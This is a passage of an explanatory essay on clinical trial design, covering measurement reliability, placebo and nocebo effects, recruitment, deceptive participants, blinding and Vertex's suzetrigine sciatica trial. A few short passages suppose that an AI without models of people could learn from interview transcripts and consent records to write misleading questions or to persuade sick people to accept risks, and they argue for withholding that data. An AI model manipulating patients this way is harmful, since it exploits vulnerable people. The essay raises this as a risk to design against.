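reliability = variance between patients / (variance between patients + variance from measurement error)

A reliability of 1 means no measurement error. Lower reliability requires a larger trial because error adds to σ², the variance of the scores in the sample-size formula. Suppose real differences between knee patients contribute a variance of 3.2. To detect a one-point effect, a trial would need about 50 patients per group if reliability were 1, 63 if it were 0.8, and 84 if it were 0.6.

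Researchers also have to find the smallest change that patients regard as meaningful, because a large enough trial can detect a difference that nobody would notice. The usual approach is to compare changes in the score with patients' answers to a simple overall question, such as whether their pain is much better, a little better, the same or worse. The FDA calls this approach anchor-based, with the overall question as the anchor. If the scores of patients who say "much better" have typically dropped by 2 points, 2 points is a reasonable threshold. For chronic pain, researchers often use a drop of about 2 points or 30%. However, this method checks one self-report against another, because patients also supply the answers to the anchor question.

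Such a threshold applies to one patient's change, not to the difference between group averages. In the knee trial, an average advantage of 1 point could mean that a quarter of the patients gained 4 points and the rest gained nothing. So researchers may also compare how many patients in each group pass the threshold. The FDA's draft advises withholding the threshold from clinicians and others involved in the assessments, since knowing it could bias the scores.

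### The asthma experiment

Even a carefully built questionnaire can disagree with a bodily measurement. *Active Albuterol or Placebo, Sham Acupuncture, or No Intervention in Asthma* (Wechsler, Kelley and colleagues, 2011) compared the two kinds of measurement in the same patients. The drug albuterol opens the airways within minutes. The researchers recruited 46 people with asthma whose lung function had clearly improved when they knowingly took it, and 39 completed the study.

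Each patient came for twelve visits, in three rounds of four. In every round, the patient received an albuterol inhaler, a placebo inhaler, sham acupuncture and no treatment, one per visit and in random order. Neither patients nor staff knew which inhaler contained albuterol. At each visit, staff measured how much air the patient could blow out in one second (FEV1), before the treatment and every 20 minutes for two hours afterward. Patients also rated their improvement from 0 to 10, and the researchers converted these ratings to percentages.

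| Condition | Average rise in FEV1 | Self-rated improvement | Visits with a rise in FEV1 of at least 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albuterol inhaler | 20.1% | 50% | 77% |
| Placebo inhaler | 7.5% | 45% | 24% |
| Sham acupuncture | 7.3% | 46% | 20% |
| No treatment | 7.1% | 21% | 18% |

Albuterol improved lung function, while the two placebos improved it no more than waiting did. Yet patients rated all three treatments about equally good and clearly better than nothing. If the researchers had relied on ratings alone, they might have concluded that albuterol had no effect of its own. They might also have concluded that sham acupuncture treats asthma if the trial had not included a placebo group.

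Wechsler and colleagues suggest that the two measures disagreed because patients expected a treatment to help, and so felt better or noticed their symptoms less. Patients may also be poor judges of airflow, since many people with asthma don't realize how restricted their breathing is until a drug improves it. And some may have had no symptoms while sitting in the clinic, which would have left little for albuterol to relieve. The researchers couldn't check this because they didn't record symptoms before each treatment.

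Another possibility is that patients wanted to please the staff. The researchers think this unlikely, because patients reported some improvement even without treatment, when they had no reason to. This argument is weak because, as the researchers also note, patients overwhelmingly reported no improvement without treatment, which is what people eager to give the expected answer would do.

Nobody had validated the rating scale for this use, and it couldn't record worsening symptoms. It was a visual analog scale, on which patients typically mark a point along a line. The FDA now generally advises against this format, mainly because it can't be used over the phone, the line may vary in length between screens, and more answers go missing. These faults could have hidden a modest advantage of albuterol over placebo, but they don't easily explain why both placebos beat no treatment by more than 20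 points.

FEV1 also depends on effort, so hopeful patients might have blown harder after a placebo. They showed no sign of this, since FEV1 results were almost the same with the placebos as with no treatment. That is mildly reassuring about the lung measurements in the rentosertib trial, although a two-hour experiment in asthma may not apply to months of treatment for another disease.

The number of patients a trial needs can depend heavily on its endpoint. Albuterol's advantage over the placebo inhaler was 1.48 standard deviations for lung function (FEV1) and 0.21 for self-rated improvement. If those are the true effects, the sample-size formula gives fewer than ten patients per group for a trial that uses FEV1 and about 356 for one that uses the ratings.

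A trial testing whether albuterol opens the airways should measure FEV1. This is important in asthma because a patient who feels better after a placebo still has narrowed airways and may put off getting help. But FEV1 does not measure whether patients feel better. Wechsler and colleagues recommend relying more on objective measurements, but they acknowledge that emergency visits and quality of life may matter more to patients. A good asthma trial therefore needs both bodily measurements and patients' reports. Trials for migraine and hot flushes have to rely mostly on patients' reports, which makes the comparison with placebo more important.

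### Side effects that patients don't mention

A company that judges its drug by survival or a blood test still relies on patients' reports for much of its safety data. Blood tests can reveal liver damage, a known risk of fezolinetant. But nausea, dizziness and fatigue usually enter the records only if the patient mentions them and a staff member writes them down. Patients may not know whether a symptom comes from the drug or the disease, and some symptoms arise because patients expect them.

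Tong and colleagues cite evidence that the checklists doctors fill in during trials captured only 7% of the symptoms patients experienced. They also describe a review of 233 trials of drugs that prevent transplant rejection, which found selective reporting and poorly defined side effects. The 7% figure may not apply to other diseases or to staff who ask more thoroughly, but underreporting on that scale could hide a common side effect. Suppose 30 of 100 patients on a drug have fatigue, compared with 10 of 100 on placebo. If staff record 7% of the cases in each group, they will record about two cases on the drug and one on placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

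Asking patients directly about a list of symptoms finds more of them, but somebody still has to choose and word the questions.

### The three questions

When a trial's endpoint is something like death or viral load, behavior affects the result mainly through whether patients take the drug and get other care. Measuring a patient-reported outcome is itself a matter of behavior, because the patient has to interpret a question and decide how to answer it.

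The need to predict behavior depends on whether a suitable measure already exists. An AI without human models could take a validated pain scale and calculate its reliability from existing data. It would struggle to develop a new questionnaire because it could not anticipate how patients would misread the questions. Reasner and colleagues report that the FDA recently accepted two AI-based tools for further development, both meant to make established measures more consistent or practical. An AI tool needs a human model to interpret what patients say, but not to measure the area of a rash.

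Final scores reveal relatively little about patients' behavior, answers to individual questions reveal more, and transcripts of cognitive interviews reveal the most. The FDA asks questionnaire developers to document these interviews, in which patients explain how they understood a question and why they chose their answer. Researchers need that knowledge to write fair questions, but it would also help an AI write misleading ones, so designers of an AI built without models of people should keep the transcripts away from it.

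## Recruiting participants

Once a company has chosen its endpoint, it has to find patients to measure it in. In Insilico's phase 2a trial of rentosertib, each site enrolled only about one patient every three months. A better molecule would not have sped up enrollment much. Before a patient can enter a trial, the company has to write eligibility rules that the patient meets, a nearby clinic has to take part, a doctor usually has to mention the trial, and the patient has to agree.

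### From eligibility rules to a signature

The company writes the eligibility criteria, and regulators and ethics committees review them. Some criteria protect people, such as one that excludes patients with failing kidneys from a trial of a drug that the kidneys clear. Others make patients more alike, so that their scores vary less. The average number of criteria in a phase 3 trial rose from 31 in 2015 to 35 in 2025, according to slides from the Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative (CTTI, 2026).

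Next, the company invites hospitals and clinics to serve as sites, and many of them don't answer. *Supplementing electronic health records through sample collection and patient diaries* describes a study that involved no experimental drug and asked patients for saliva samples and diaries. The researchers invited 252 medical practices, but 104 never replied and 71 declined. The practices that agreed had only 859 of the 3,974 patients who seemed eligible, so the study lost more than three quarters of its candidates before asking any patients to take part. In the end, 117 people consented.

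Most cancer patients also have no trial they can join. Cancer researcher Joseph Unger and his colleagues combined 13 studies with 8,883 patients and found that 55.6% had no trial available to them and another 21.5% were ineligible (HealthDay, 2019). The choices of doctors and patients could therefore affect enrollment for only about 23%.

Doctors then decide which patients to tell. In an Australian survey, *Access to clinical trials among oncology patients*, 38% of cancer outpatients (146 people) remembered being invited to a trial, and 129 of them said they had accepted. This suggests that more patients would join trials than are invited, although doctors may invite the patients they expect to agree, and patients may forget an offer they turned down. A doctor's advice also matters. In *Unique perception of clinical trials by Korean cancer patients*, the most common reasons for joining a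 trial were a doctor's recommendation (26.8%) and a lack of other treatments (26.4%). Patients who had learned about trials from doctors were more willing to join, and those who had learned about them from the mass media were less willing.

During informed consent, staff explain the trial's purpose, procedures and risks to interested patients, and those who agree sign a form but may still leave at any time. *Video intervention increases participation of black breast cancer patients in therapeutic trials* followed 200 patients who had watched a video about trials. A trial was available for 54 of them, and 15 declined for reasons that did not concern the drug. Eight said they lacked time, five felt overwhelmed by their diagnosis, one had relatives who disapproved, and one distrusted the researchers' intentions because of race. Of the 39 who signed, 11 turned out to be ineligible after new laboratory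 results or a change in their disease, and one withdrew, so 27 enrolled.

Patients must also accept being assigned a treatment at random. *Does Random Treatment Assignment Cause Harm to Research Participants?* reviewed 25 studies with 17,934 eligible patients. The share who agreed to random assignment ranged from 29% to 89%, with a median of 47%. The studies date from 1984 to 2002 and include trials of surgery and counseling. Acceptance could be higher in an ordinary drug trial, because patients may mind random assignment less when it decides which of two identical-looking pills they take than when it decides whether they have an operation.

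### The arithmetic of enrollment

If every site opens on the same day and recruits at a steady rate, then

months to enroll = patients needed / (number of sites × patients per site per month)

Suppose a phase 3 trial needs 630 patients and has 60 sites, each enrolling one patient every two months. Together they enroll 30 patients a month, so enrollment takes 21 months. If a third of the sites enroll no one, the other 40 enroll 20 patients a month and need 31.5 months. The company could return to 21 months by opening 90 sites and expecting 30 to enroll no one, but it would have to sign contracts and train staff at all 90. In practice, sites also open at different times. If the original 60 open evenly over the first six months, enrollment takes 24 months even if every site then enrolls at the planned rate.

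A third is a pessimistic estimate of the share of sites that enroll no one, but not of the share that enroll one patient or none. The Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development found that 11% of sites enroll no patients and another 37% enroll fewer than planned (*89% of trials meet enrollment, but timelines slip, half of sites under-enroll*, 2013). If 11% of sites enrolled no one, the example trial would take about 23.6 months. The trade magazine Applied Clinical Trials cites other industry benchmarks in which about a third of sites enroll one patient or none. Labiotech's *Almost 20% of cancer trials have recruited only one patient* reports that 19% of 11,826 sites in recent cancer trials enrolled exactly one patient, based on an analysis by a company that sells trial data.

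Staff also have to screen more people than they enroll. Applied Clinical Trials reports Tufts data from 151 trials, which screened an average of 928 people and enrolled an average of 622. At that ratio, the example trial would have to screen about 940 people to enroll its 630 participants.

Companies have responded by opening more sites. CTTI's slides show that the average phase 3 trial grew from 597 patients at 65 sites in 2015 to 737 patients at 106 sites in 2025, so patients per site fell from about nine to seven.

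In 2013, Tufts CSDD found that 89% of trials met their enrollment targets but typically took nearly twice as long as planned. *Benchmarking Site Activation and Patient Enrollment* (2024) compared Tufts data from 2012, 2019 and 2023, and found that most studies enrolled more people than planned and that timelines were shorter than expected. Recruitment may have improved, or companies may have learned to plan for slow recruitment.

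### How often recruitment fails

The registry ClinicalTrials.gov records which trials stop early and usually why. *Exploring scalable assessment methods for terminated trials in ClinicalTrials.gov* (Yerunkar, Carlisle and colleagues, 2026) reports that 217 of 2,253 trials at university medical centers in Germany stopped early, as did 150 of 1,091 at those in California. Of these 367 trials, 177 (48%) stopped because too few people were enrolling. Only 32 stopped because of evidence that the treatment was not working, and 15 because of evidence of harm.

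Low accrual therefore ended about 5% of all 3,344 trials, but this probably understates how often recruitment fails. Yerunkar and colleagues left out trials that never enrolled anyone, the worst failures of recruitment. Trials can also finish without reaching their targets, and the completed Californian trials enrolled only 83% of the participants they had planned for. But a sponsor may write "slow accrual" when doctors have stopped referring patients because the drug looked toxic or useless. The sample also leaves out company trials with no link to these universities, covers only trials that ended by 2017, and includes treatments other than drugs.

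Poor recruitment accounts for a smaller share of early stops in a broader set of drug trials. Clinical Trials Arena, a trade publication, reports that low enrollment ended 25.4% of the trials that stopped early between 2010 and 2021. Sponsors gave no specific reason for another 24.1%, so low enrollment ended about a third of the trials for which they did give one.

These trials can take years and still produce little evidence. The German and Californian trials that stopped for non-scientific reasons, mostly low accrual, had a median of 14 participants and ran for a median of 974 days. *Terminated Trials in the ClinicalTrials.gov Results Database* (Williams, Tse and colleagues, 2015) found that the typical trial in an older sample of 905 terminated trials had reached 30% of its recruitment target. If the knee trial stopped at 30%, it would have about 19 patients per group instead of 63, and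 its power would fall from 80% to about 34%.

Many other trials are slow. Sullenger, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *Characteristics of interventional clinical trials registered in ClinicalTrials.gov, 2018–2023*, followed 7,993 trials that began in 2018 and had at least one site in the United States. Within about five years, 4,832 (60.5%) were complete and 12.1% had stopped early. Another 8.3% were still recruiting, and 12.0% had closed enrollment but were still treating or following patients. An unfinished trial may still be on schedule, because a cancer trial may be designed to follow patients for many years. The sample again excludes trials that enrolled no one, and fewer than half of the trials tested a drug. The rest included trials of devices, surgery and behavioral programs.

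### Who volunteers

Randomization makes the drug and placebo groups similar to each other, but it can't make them similar to patients who never enrolled. Suppose a painkiller lowers pain by 1.5 points in people under 65 and by 0.5 points in older people. A trial in which 80% of patients are under 65 will find an average benefit of 1.3 points. In a clinic where only 40% are under 65, the same drug will lower pain by 0.9 points on average. The trial's result is correct for its participants but overstates the benefit for the clinic's patients. If the drug worked equally well at every age, the difference in age would not matter.

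Volunteers differ from other patients, though not always in the direction one might expect. *Identifying strategies to maximise recruitment and retention of practices and patients* describes a trial in Ireland of better care for heart disease, which invited 1,795 patients and enrolled 903. Men made up 69.9% of participants and 62.5% of non-participants, while the average age was the same. The review of random assignment compared the initial health of participants with that of eligible patients who stayed out. It found no clear difference in 17 of the 25 studies, while participants were less healthy in seven and healthier in one. But these comparisons cover only eligible patients, and eligibility rules often exclude the frailest people and those with several diseases.

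Regulators take these differences seriously. In July 2025, the FDA's cancer drug advisers met to discuss two trials in which fewer than 5% of patients came from the United States, according to the lung cancer organization LUNGevity (2026). The advisers were also concerned that older adults and Black patients were underrepresented.

### People who lie to qualify

Eligibility rules work only if applicants answer honestly, and some have reasons not to. Devine, Waters and colleagues (2013), in *Concealment and fabrication by experienced research subjects*, surveyed 100 people who had joined at least two studies in the past year. Three quarters had at some time hidden health information to avoid exclusion. A quarter had exaggerated symptoms, and 14% had pretended to have a condition. More than 40% had taken part in two studies at once without telling the researchers, according to Live Science's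 *Medical Research Subjects Who Lie Can Mess Up Study Results*.

These participants were unusually experienced. They had joined about 12 trials a year on average, according to an article from Stanford. The article also describes a review of 90 papers in which 3 to 25% of healthy participants were deceitful in some way. The rate among ordinary patients with arthritis or high cholesterol could be much lower.

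Fernandez Lynch, Joffe and colleagues measured lying in a more representative group in *Association Between Financial Incentives and Participant Deception About Study Eligibility* (2019). They offered 2,275 American adults $5, $10 or $20 for a one-minute online survey about vaccines. In a control group whose payment did not depend on the answer, 52.2% said they had recently had a flu vaccine, compared with 63.1% of people who could earn $5 only if they had been vaccinated. If 47.8% were really unvaccinated, the extra 10.9 percentage points mean that about 23% of the unvaccinated people lied. Across all the groups, the estimate ranged from 10.5% to 22.8%, and larger payments did not raise it. But the survey carried no medical risk and nobody checked the answers, so people might lie less to get an experimental drug. They might also lie more for a payment of several thousand dollars.

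Volunteers who lie about their age or health can endanger themselves. *Stories like ours continue*, a study of former serial trial volunteers in South India, describes a man over 50 who got into a study for people under 45 with documents that gave his age as 39. The lie was discovered only after he died. Another volunteer hid his headaches and mild hypertension.

Lies can also hide a drug's effect. Someone who invents knee pain and then reports a cure will do so whether they receive the drug or placebo. Suppose genuine patients have an average final pain score of 5.6 on placebo and 4.6 on the drug, and 10% of each group are pretenders who report a final score of 0. The difference between the groups shrinks from 1 point to 0.9, and the false zeros make the scores vary much more. The trial would then need about 115 participants per group instead of 63. *Frequency of concealment, fabrication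 and falsification of study data by deceptive subjects* (Devine, Pingitore and colleagues, 2021) cites a model in which having 10% such participants more than doubles the required sample.

Enrolling in two trials at once is also a problem, because a person on placebo in one may be taking an active drug in the other. Researchers in South Africa enrolled 7,046 women in HIV prevention trials and checked their identity numbers against a shared database. In 2008 they still found 192 who had also joined another organization's trial, according to *Experiences in conducting multiple community-based HIV prevention trials among women in KwaZulu-Natal*. The women's reasons included money and better care, and some wanted a place in a new trial before their current one ended. The researchers say the double enrollment did not affect the results. Enrolling repeatedly under a false identity seems to be rarer.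 Devine and colleagues interviewed 59 people who admitted to deceiving researchers. Only 3% had done this in the past year, while 48% had concealed that they were in another study.

### Ways to make recruitment easier

Broader eligibility rules let more patients in and make the result apply to more people. Devine and colleagues suggest that overly strict rules encourage lying. But scores may vary more in a more diverse group, and patients with other illnesses may face greater risks. If broader rules raised the standard deviation in the knee trial from 2 to 2.5, the trial would need about 56% more patients, so the rules would save time only if they sped up enrollment by more than that.

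Requiring fewer visits helps people who live far away or can't miss work, but it also means less supervision. *Detecting Deception and Ensuring Data Integrity*, a paper on a behavioral trial run through smartphones, notes that remote trials can reach people who would otherwise be left out, but may lose people who are unwilling or unable to use the technology. Staff who never meet a participant also have fewer chances to notice a false identity or an invented illness. A drug trial may still need visits for scans and blood tests.

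Many companies add sites in other countries because sites there tend to enroll more patients. *State of Clinical Trials* (Hernandez and Sullenger, 2025) reports that in cardiovascular trials, North America had the most sites, 1,377, but the lowest median enrollment, eight patients per site. Friends of Cancer Research, an advocacy group, reports that sites outside the United States also scale up faster. But American regulators want evidence from patients and clinics like those in the United States, as the July 2025 meeting showed. Companies must also translate the consent forms and questionnaires into each added language, and patients may understand the translations differently.

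AI-triggered trial notices did not clearly raise enrollment among 20,707 cancer patients in *Clinical Trial Notifications Triggered by Artificial Intelligence–Detected Cancer Progression*. This suggests that better information about who qualifies may not be enough to increase enrollment.

### Counting patients and persuading them

Recruitment affects a trial's result less directly than a patient's pain score does, because randomization comes after consent. But people's decisions to enroll determine how many patients the trial has and who its result applies to. False answers at screening can also distort the result.

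Some of the planning requires only a crude prediction of behavior, such as how many patients each clinic will enroll per month. An AI without models of people could estimate those rates from enrollment in earlier trials and calculate how many sites to open. It would be far worse at working out why a clinic had stopped referring patients, or at writing an invitation that a frightened person could understand.

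Designers of an AI without models of people should give it monthly enrollment counts, which reveal little about how people think, but withhold records of who refused, what reasons they gave, and which explanation changed their minds. The AI could learn from those records how to persuade sick people to accept a risk. A safer or more effective drug may make consent easier to give, but a person still has to decide whether to take part.

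## Blinding and the effects of expectation

Most people who join a trial hope that the new drug will help them, and the doctors who run it usually hope so too. Blinding keeps those hopes equal in the two groups, but only while nobody can tell who is taking the drug, and some drugs have effects that are obvious to patients. Even when nobody guesses, expectation and the ordinary ups and downs of an illness can improve the scores in both groups so much that the drug's own effect is hard to see.

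### How researchers hide the treatment

A manufacturer makes placebo pills that match the drug in size, color, coating and taste, and packs both in bottles that differ only in a code number. The list that links codes to treatments stays with a pharmacist or an outside firm until the trial ends, unless a doctor needs it in an emergency. For an injected drug, the placebo group gets injections of salt water. If the drug is cloudy, a nurse with no other part in the trial can give it from a covered syringe.

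Blinding takes more work when a trial compares a pill with an injection. In a double-dummy design, every patient gets both, one real and one fake, which makes the routine more demanding. In VOICE, an HIV prevention trial, a similar arrangement meant that some women took two tablets a day instead of one.

Researchers try to blind patients, the staff who treat them, the assessors who measure the results and sometimes the statisticians, but they can't always blind everyone. A surgeon knows which operation took place, and a doctor who sees a patient's cholesterol drop by half can work out who has the drug. The laboratory can withhold such results from the doctor, and a separate assessor can examine the patient without seeing the chart. A separate assessor doesn't help when the endpoint is a pain score, because patients rate their own pain.

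### Guessing from the drug's effects

Obesity drugs are a clear case of functional unblinding, in which people guess the treatment from its effects. The 68-week STEP 1 trial (Wilding et al., 2021) compared weekly injections of semaglutide with matching placebo injections. Patients lost an average of 14.9% of their weight on the drug and 2.4% on placebo. Nausea affected 44% of the drug group and 17% of the placebo group. Someone who started at 105 kg and lost 15 kg could tell from the weight loss that they were on the drug.

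A patient's correct guess about which treatment they are getting can change a trial's results, though it can't directly change the reading on a scale. A patient who knows the drug is real may rate climbing stairs as easier. One who concludes that the injections are salt water may give up dieting or leave the trial.

Side effects can make a useless drug look effective. Suppose a painkiller does nothing for pain but dries the mouths of half the people who take it. Those people become sure they have the real drug and rate their pain one point lower, so the drug group averages half a point less pain than the placebo group. In a trial like the knee example, researchers would declare this drug effective about 29% of the time, instead of 2.5%.

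Some researchers ask patients at the end of a trial which treatment they think they had. The answers are hard to interpret because patients may guess correctly from the drug's benefit, such as pain relief. Asking in the first few days, before any benefit is likely, avoids part of this problem. Trials can also make guessing harder by using an active placebo, which imitates the drug's side effects without treating the disease, although no placebo can imitate an effect as obvious as losing 15 kg. Gilron and colleagues (2005) used a low dose of lorazepam, a sedative, as the placebo in a trial of morphine and gabapentin for nerve pain.

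### What the placebo response consists of

The placebo response is the whole change in the placebo group, and expectation causes only part of it. Some patients recover naturally. Others entered the trial during a bad week and then return toward their usual state, which statisticians call regression to the mean.

Regression to the average needs no change in anyone's illness. Suppose a clinic's patients have an average pain score of 5, and a trial selects those with high scores, who average 6.5 in the week before treatment. If r is the correlation between patients' scores in two different weeks, and scores vary equally in both, then

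expected later score = 5 + r × (6.5 − 5)

With r = 0.6, the selected patients will average 5.9 a few weeks later. Their pain has fallen by 0.6 points without treatment.

Entry rules add to the problem by giving people a reason to exaggerate. The sciatica trial described below required an average pain score of at least 4 out of 10 over seven days, according to DecenTrialz's *Evaluation of Efficacy and Safety of VX-548 for Painful Lumbosacral Radiculopathy (PLSR)*. A patient whose pain is 3.5 may round it up to get in, and a clinic that earns a fee for each enrolled patient has little reason to object. After enrollment, patients can stop exaggerating. If a fifth of them added two points at entry and then stop, the group's average falls by 0.4 points even if nobody's pain changes.

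To separate the effect of expectation from other causes of the placebo response, a trial needs a group that gets no treatment, as in the asthma experiment. Most drug trials have no such group, so the share of their placebo response due to expectation is unknown.

A large placebo response does not by itself hide a drug's effect. If pain falls by 2 points on placebo and the drug always takes off one more, the drug group improves by 3 points and the difference is still 1. The difference shrinks when patients have less pain left for the drug to relieve. Suppose 40% of patients would be free of pain by the end anyway, and the drug takes one point off the pain of the rest. The average difference is then 0.6 points, and the knee trial would need about 175 patients per group instead of 63. Patients who exaggerated mild pain to get into the trial reduce the difference in a similar way. Expectation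 might too, if hope and the drug relieve the same part of the pain. The difference may also shrink because patients on placebo take more ordinary painkillers until they feel about as well as those on the drug.

### Suzetrigine and the sciatica trial

Suzetrigine blocks NaV1.8, a channel that pain-sensing nerves use to transmit signals. Vertex, the American company that developed it, tested it against sciatica, in which damage to a nerve root in the lower back sends pain down the leg. The phase 2 trial randomly assigned 218 patients to 12 weeks of the drug or placebo, and they rated their leg pain every day from 0 to 10. Vertex announced the results in December 2024:

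| | Suzetrigine | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the pain analysis | 102 | 100 |
| Average pain at the start | 6.33 | 6.05 |
| Change at week 12 | −2.02 | −1.98 |
| 95% confidence interval | −2.40 to −1.64 | −2.36 to −1.60 |
| Patients with any adverse event | 22.9% | 32.4% |

Vertex correctly reported that the trial had met its primary endpoint, but the placebo met it too. Fierce Biotech's *Vertex's pain trial hits endpoint but sinks stock* explained that the endpoint was the change since the start of treatment, not the comparison with placebo.

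The company also stressed that it had not designed the trial to compare the two groups statistically, but its figures allow a rough comparison. The drug's advantage was 0.04 points, with a 95% interval from about −0.5 to 0.6. The intervals imply a standard deviation of about 2, so a trial of this size had roughly a 94% chance of detecting a one-point advantage and a 43% chance of detecting half a point. A one-point advantage is therefore unlikely in these patients under these conditions.

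The trial can't show why suzetrigine's advantage over placebo was so small. Blocking NaV1.8 may do little for sciatica, or the drug may work but natural recovery, exaggerated entry scores or expectation left it little pain to relieve. Either would produce nearly equal averages in the two groups. A third group taking a drug already known to work would have helped tell these explanations apart, because if that drug had also failed to beat placebo, the fault would probably have been in the trial. But no drug is approved specifically for this kind of sciatica, so Vertex had no obvious choice. Functional unblinding is a less likely problem here, since adverse events were less common on suzetrigine than on placebo.

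Vertex believes the placebo response masked a real effect. In Vertex's *Special Call* (2024), a conference call with investors, chief executive Reshma Kewalramani said the placebo response had varied widely between sites. At about 40% of the sites, pain on placebo fell by less than two points. When the company looked at these sites alone, pain fell by 1.86 points on the drug and 0.86 on placebo. Kewalramani gave weight to the finding partly because the drug group improved about as much at these sites as in the whole trial, but she called it "hypothesis generating, not conclusive."

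Selecting sites by their placebo results would produce a gap between drug and placebo even if the drug did nothing. Suppose patients in both groups improve by 2 points on average, with a standard deviation of 2, and every site has five placebo patients. By chance, the placebo average will be below 2 at about half of the sites, and across those sites it will be about 1.3. The drug patients there will still improve by 2 points on average, because their scores played no part in the selection. The useless drug therefore appears to beat placebo by 0.7 points. The drug group also improves as much at these sites as in the whole trial, which is the pattern Kewalramani found reassuring. If staff at some sites had really raised everyone's hopes, we would expect patients on the drug to do better at those sites too, unless hope and the drug relieved the same pain.

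Philip Nadeau, an analyst on the call, objected that if the drug beat placebo by a point at 40% of the sites and the overall result was a tie, placebo must have done better at the other sites, by about a point in his estimate. Kewalramani replied that placebo's advantage there was only about 0.2 points. If these are simple averages, the low-placebo sites must have had only about a fifth of the patients, or some 20 per group. With groups that small, a one-point difference could be due to chance even if nobody had selected the sites.

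*From ion channel biology to clinical practice*, a review of the drug, interprets the nearly identical changes as a sign of no clinically meaningful benefit over placebo in sciatica. It also notes that Vertex released the results only in a press release. Quartr's *Vertex Pharmaceuticals (VRTX) Study Result summary* (2026), dated July 8, repeats the results from 2024 and adds no new data.

Suzetrigine does relieve some kinds of pain. *Suzetrigine*, another review, lists two phase 3 trials in which the drug beat placebo over the 48 hours after surgery, one with 1,118 patients who had a tummy tuck and one with 1,073 who had a bunion removed. Averaged over the two days, its advantage was about 1.0 point in the first trial and 0.6 in the second. The FDA approved it for acute pain in January 2025 as Journavx. These results make it harder to dismiss the drug as a treatment for sciatica, but pain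 from a fresh wound may depend on NaV1.8 to a different degree than pain from a damaged nerve root.

### The later trials in chronic pain

Vertex had planned a phase 3 trial of suzetrigine in sciatica that would control the placebo response better. Fierce Pharma's *Vertex narrows near-term development plan for Journavx after FDA naysays broad label* reported in August 2025 that the company had postponed it. The FDA saw no path at that time to approval for nerve pain in general, so Vertex chose to run a second phase 3 trial in diabetic nerve pain instead. It is therefore still unclear whether suzetrigine helps sciatica.

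The earlier phase 2 trial in diabetic nerve pain is also largely inconclusive. Pain in its 192 patients fell by 2.18 to 2.26 points, with little difference between doses, and by a similar amount with pregabalin, an established drug. The trial had no placebo group, and patients with sciatica improved nearly as much on placebo as on the drug.

The phase 3 trials do compare suzetrigine with placebo. The first, which began in October 2024, also includes an established drug, whose results can show whether the trial could detect pain relief. It should finish on May 31, 2027, according to FDAAA TrialsTracker's *NCT06628908*. The second was enrolling patients, with 734 planned, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Evaluation of Efficacy and Safety of Suzetrigine (SUZ) for Pain*.

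### Reducing the placebo response

On the investor call, Kewalramani described several ways to control the placebo response. The sciatica trial had already used the conventional ones: few sites, strict entry criteria, and training to make patients' pain ratings consistent. Patients on placebo still improved by almost two points. They might have improved more without these precautions, but one trial isn't enough to tell.

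Some direct evidence supports training patients to rate their pain. Treister and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned patients with diabetic nerve pain to training or no training before a trial of pregabalin. In the training, staff applied pressure of varying strength and told patients how closely their ratings followed it. Among the 51 patients who completed the study, pain on placebo fell by about 0.3 points in trained patients and 1.5 in untrained patients. The difference is large, but the study was small and needs repeating.

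In a placebo run-in, everyone takes placebo before randomization, and the researchers exclude those who improve a lot. This should remove some people who exaggerated their symptoms or enrolled during a bad week. But a patient who improves once by chance may not do so again, and others will improve by chance after randomization. The sciatica trial had a seven-day run-in, but only to measure patients' starting pain.

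In an enrichment design, by contrast, everyone takes the drug first, and only those whose pain falls go on to the comparison. In a withdrawal design, the researchers then switch some of them to placebo and see whether the pain returns. These designs can make a real effect easier to find, but the result applies only to people who seemed to respond. Patients who have already taken the drug may also recognize its effects and notice when those effects stop, which is another source of functional unblinding.

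Using fewer sites makes it easier to train everyone well but slows enrollment, which Kewalramani was willing to accept. The first phase 3 trial in diabetic nerve pain still has many sites. Syfrah's *NCT06628908* lists 76 active sites for a planned 1,100 patients, or about 14 per site. The results may show whether suzetrigine beats placebo, but they won't show which precaution helped, because the trial doesn't randomly assign different precautions to sites.

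### Side effects from expectation

Expectation can also make people feel worse, which researchers call the nocebo effect. Statins, the most common cholesterol drugs, are well suited to studying it because many people stop taking them after muscle pain or other complaints. *Side Effect Patterns in a Crossover Trial* (Howard, Wood and colleagues, 2021) reports the results of SAMSON, a trial that enrolled 60 people who had given up statins because of side effects.

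Each participant received twelve bottles, one for each month of a year. Four contained atorvastatin, a statin, four contained placebo, and four were empty. The order was random, and participants could not tell the statin from the placebo, though they obviously knew when a bottle was empty. Every day they used a phone app to rate their symptoms on a scale up to 100. The average scores were:

| Month | Average symptom score |
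|---|---|
| No tablets | 8.0 |
| Placebo | 15.4 |
| Statin | 16.3 |

Symptoms rose by 8.3 points when people took the statin and by 7.4 points, about 90% as much, when they took placebo. The suffering was real, and *Why Do I Get Side Effects?*, an article about such trials, shows one participant who stopped the tablets before the end of the month because the symptoms were so severe. Half of the participants had restarted statins six months after the trial.

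Expecting harm may not account for all of the 7.4 points. Participants knew when they were taking no tablets, so in those months they may have expected to feel well and paid less attention to ordinary aches. They had also already blamed statins for their symptoms, and other people might react less strongly. A trial of 60 people also cannot rule out rare muscle damage. StatinWISE, a similar trial with 200 patients, found no difference in muscle symptoms between statin and placebo periods. It had no periods without tablets, so it could not measure how much taking any tablet added to symptoms.

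The nocebo effect makes it harder to tell which side effects a drug causes. If a third of a placebo group reports adverse events, as in the sciatica trial, counting complaints in the drug group alone would greatly overstate the drug's harms.

### How much blinding matters on average

These cases suggest that trials without blinding should give misleading results. Savović and colleagues (2012) found some support for this in BRANDO, an analysis of 1,973 trials. Trials that were not clearly double-blind exaggerated benefits by about 13% on average, measured by the odds ratio, and by about 22% when the outcome was subjective. (The odds ratio compares the odds of an outcome, such as continued pain, between the treated and comparison groups.)

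MetaBLIND, by Moustgaard and colleagues (2020), found no such average difference. The researchers collected 1,153 trials from 142 meta-analyses, each of which combined trials of the same treatment. Within each meta-analysis, they divided the odds ratio from the trials without blinding by the one from the blinded trials, then averaged these ratios across meta-analyses. A ratio below 1 means that the treatment looked better in the trials without blinding. The average was 0.91 for blinding patients who reported their own outcomes, across 18 meta-analyses, and 1.01 for blinding assessors who judged subjective outcomes.

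MetaBLIND is good evidence against a large bias that affects all trials equally, but much weaker evidence that blinding is unnecessary when patients report the results. The 95% interval around 0.91 ran from 0.61 to 1.34, so BRANDO's figure of 0.78 for subjective outcomes is well within it. Trials with and without blinding also differ in other ways, such as size and quality, which could hide a bias or create one. And if patients in some supposedly blinded trials guessed their treatment, the comparison was partly between trials that were all effectively unblinded. Moustgaard and colleagues called for replication and advised researchers to keep using blinding.

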